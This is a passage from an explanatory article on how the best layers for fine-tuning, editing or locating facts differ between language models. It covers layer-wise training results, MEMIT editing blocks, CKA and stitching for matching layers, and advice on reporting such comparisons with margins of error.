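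|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.3 points | 5.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7 points | 20.8 points |
| Mistral 7B | 39.8 points | 17.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.8 points | −47.7 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.8 points | 12.9 points |

If each model were equally likely to favour early or late layers, there would be a 1 in 32 chance (about 3%) that all five favoured late ones. The study tests five such contrasts, one for each kind of material, so the result for facts is encouraging but not conclusive. The sizes of the differences are also somewhat noisy. For Llama, the same difference for facts was 42.7 points in the study's main experiment.

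Early layers were better for acquiring new words in four models, as in the original experiment. In Qwen2.5 14B, however, they were almost 48 points worse than late layers, so relying on the Llama result would have led a developer to choose the worse layers for that model.

To compare the influence of model and material, the researchers gave each training run a profile of nine numbers, the differences between training one block and training all layers for three blocks on three scores. Three runs of each combination of five models and five kinds of material produced 75 profiles. The choice of model explained 34.2% of the variation between profiles, and the kind of material (the "learning objective") explained 25.0%. The remaining 40.8% comes from differences between repeated runs and from interactions, where the effect of the material depends on the model.

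An invented example shows how an interaction affects these percentages. In model A, late layers are 20 points worse than early ones for words and 40 points better for facts, while in model B they are 40 points better for both. The four values average 25, and their squared distances from that average add up to 2,700. The difference between the models' averages, the difference between words and facts, and the interaction each account for 900, or a third, even though there is no noise and the two models have the same value for facts.

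The 34.2% covers all five kinds of material, and much of it could come from disagreements like the one over new words, so it isn't evidence that models disagree about where to add facts. The 40.8% includes noise, so it doesn't measure how much models disagree. The researchers ran each combination three times and could have separated the noise from the interactions, but they report only the total. The 25.0% compares facts with words, rules and procedures, so it doesn't measure how much relation types differ.

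Ramnauth and Scassellati chose the number of training examples per item using Llama and reused it for the other models. If that number is too small for a model, the model will learn little whichever layers are trained, and the differences between blocks may shrink or become erratic. Some of the variation attributed to the model may therefore come from undertraining.

With ten examples per item, training all of Gemma's layers on causes and effects gave 51.2% acquisition and 16.0% transfer. With 24 examples, the scores rose to 92.7% and 57.3%. Gemma was the only model in which middle layers had no advantage over early ones for this material. The researchers used 24 examples only when training all layers, so it is unclear whether the advantage would have appeared with more examples.

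### Default editing layers in four models

Knowledge editing has the same problem. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that the default layers in published methods did not carry over reliably between four models. For each model, the researchers used MEMIT to edit 500 facts in every possible block of four neighbouring layers. They ranked the blocks by success on the edited prompts and on paraphrases, and chose the one with the best combined rank.

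The best block to edit was layers 1–4 in Llama 3 8B, layers 7–10 in Qwen2.5 7B, and layers 4–7 in the two diffusion models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B. Dream's training started from the weights of Qwen2.5, and the two models have the same number of layers and the same tokenizer, yet their best blocks are three layers apart. Further training with a different objective may have moved the best place to edit, although the editing procedure also differs slightly between the two kinds of model.

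Adding up ranks ignores how much better one block is than another, so gaps between layer numbers may matter less than they appear to. In a smaller test on LLaDA 1.5, a later version of LLaDA, blocks starting at layers 2, 4 and 6 each succeeded on 95% of edited prompts. Their scores on paraphrases were 57%, 59% and 56%. The test used only 100 facts, so differences this small could easily be noise.

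Causal tracing, a procedure for finding which layers to edit, did not carry over reliably from one model to another. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had already faded.

### Matching layers by similarity

Instead of assuming that equal relative depths correspond, a researcher can look for layers that represent the same texts in similar ways. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). The researcher runs both models on the same texts and collects one vector per text from a layer in each. These vectors form the rows of two matrices, X and Y, and the researcher subtracts each column's mean. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives the linear version as

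CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is between 0 and 1. It stays the same if one model's vectors are a rotated or uniformly enlarged version of the original ones, and the two models' vectors can differ in length.

Computing CKA for every pair of layers gives a table of similarities, Sᵢⱼ, between layer i of one model and layer j of the other. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) turns this table into a position for each layer j by averaging the numbers of the five most similar layers in the other model, weighted by similarity:

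position of layer j = Σᵢ (i × Sᵢⱼ) / Σᵢ Sᵢⱼ

Results from models in one family can support matching layers by relative depth. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) compared Llama 2 chat models of different sizes on programming problems and found that shallow layers were most similar to shallow ones and deep layers to deep ones, in almost the same order. But even a modest design change can alter which layers match. *Lngram* (2026) compared a model with and without an added memory component and found that several middle layers of the extended model were most similar to layers two or three places higher in the original.

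CKA has a serious weakness when used to study facts, because large differences between texts dominate the score. Suppose a layer in model A represents three texts by a single number for their topic, with values 5, −10 and 5. A layer in model B has the same number and a second one that encodes a fact, with values 1, 0 and −1. Then ‖YᵀX‖² is 150², ‖XᵀX‖ is 150, and ‖YᵀY‖ is √(150² + 2²), so CKA is 0.9999. By this measure the two layers are practically identical, although only model B's layer contains the fact. The information that separates Paris from Lyon may also be a small part of a vector.

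Whether similarity rises or falls with depth may also depend on the measure. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compared 23 language models at equal relative depths, using representations based on their Jacobians. Similarity between model families, measured by a version of CKA, rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 at 60–87% of the depth. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) used representational similarity analysis, which compares how far apart each model places the same items, and found that similarity generally fell with depth. The studies also differ in their models and in what they compare, so the measure may not be the only reason for the different results.

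The second study also found that similarity for entities was above average in the earliest layers and below average after that. A match based on ordinary text may therefore overstate similarity in the parts of a model that recall facts about entities. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) notes, in line with earlier work, that two models may also look less similar than they are if they pack the same features into overlapping directions in different ways.

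Models can also produce similar vectors through different processing. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) cites earlier research on vision models in which layers at similar depths tended to match most closely, even though the models processed images differently from layer to layer.

Stitching tests more directly whether two layers are interchangeable. A researcher runs the first model up to layer i, trains a map that converts that layer's vectors to the second model's format, and lets the second model continue from layer j. If the combined model still answers correctly, layer i supplies what the second model's later layers need, but this does not show that either layer stores the fact. Like a probe, the map can learn part of the task itself, so it should be simple and tested on facts that were not used to train it. If the tokenizers split a sentence differently, the researcher also has to decide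 which positions correspond.

A third option is to match models by what they have computed by each layer. *Convergence Without Understanding* divides each model at the first layer where a probe can predict better than chance whether the answer will be correct, and compares the models separately within each stage. Agarwal's entity onset could be used in the same way. Relation onset comes 33% of the way to entity onset in Llama 3.2 3B, 50% in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, and 58% in Phi-2. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 3B therefore match on this measure, although their relative depths were 31% and 44%. The other two models remain far apart.

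### What a sound comparison reports

Researchers who compare relations across models should publish the full curve across layers for each relation in each model, with layer numbers as well as relative depths. Readers could then see whether a peak stands out or whether half the layers do about equally well. It would also help to report how much accuracy is lost when a layer chosen on one model is used in another. If that layer scores within a point of the second model's best layer, it does not matter to a user that the two are ten layers apart.

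An estimate of the best layer needs a margin of error. Suppose two layers have true accuracies of 60% and 59%, and a researcher tests both on the same 200 facts. If the correlation between their results is 0.8, the worse layer will score higher in roughly a third of such tests. A researcher can estimate this uncertainty by drawing many random samples of the queries with replacement, finding the best layer in each sample, and reporting the range of best layers.

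A comparison should give every model the same queries and cover only facts that the models have learned. Otherwise, a low curve could mean either that a layer is a poor place to read from or that the model never learned the facts. Giving each model its own set of learned facts, as in the T-REx comparison by Ravfogel and colleagues, meets the second requirement but not the first. Using only facts that every model has learned meets both, but the resulting set is smaller and probably favours famous subjects. If three models each learned 60% of 1,000 facts independently, only about 216 facts would remain. Real models overlap much more, but a researcher should still start with a large collection.

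Models can also assign different probabilities to the correct answer, even for facts they all recall correctly. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* controlled for this by grouping facts by the probability each model assigned to the correct answer. Tracing effects were weaker in LLaDA than in Llama 3 in every group, so differences in this probability could not explain the gap. For its tests on longer answers, the study kept only answers with the same number of tokens in both models of a pair.

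When a comparison involves tuning, each model needs its own tuning budget, chosen on separate queries. The budget is the number of examples or epochs in fine-tuning, or the number of steps in a method like Contrastive-Probe. Researchers should also report how well each model learned with all layers trainable. Ramnauth and Scassellati flagged a result as a possible mismatch between model and budget if acquisition was below 60%, transfer was below 35%, or either was far below Llama's. A model that fails such a check needs more training before researchers compare its layers.
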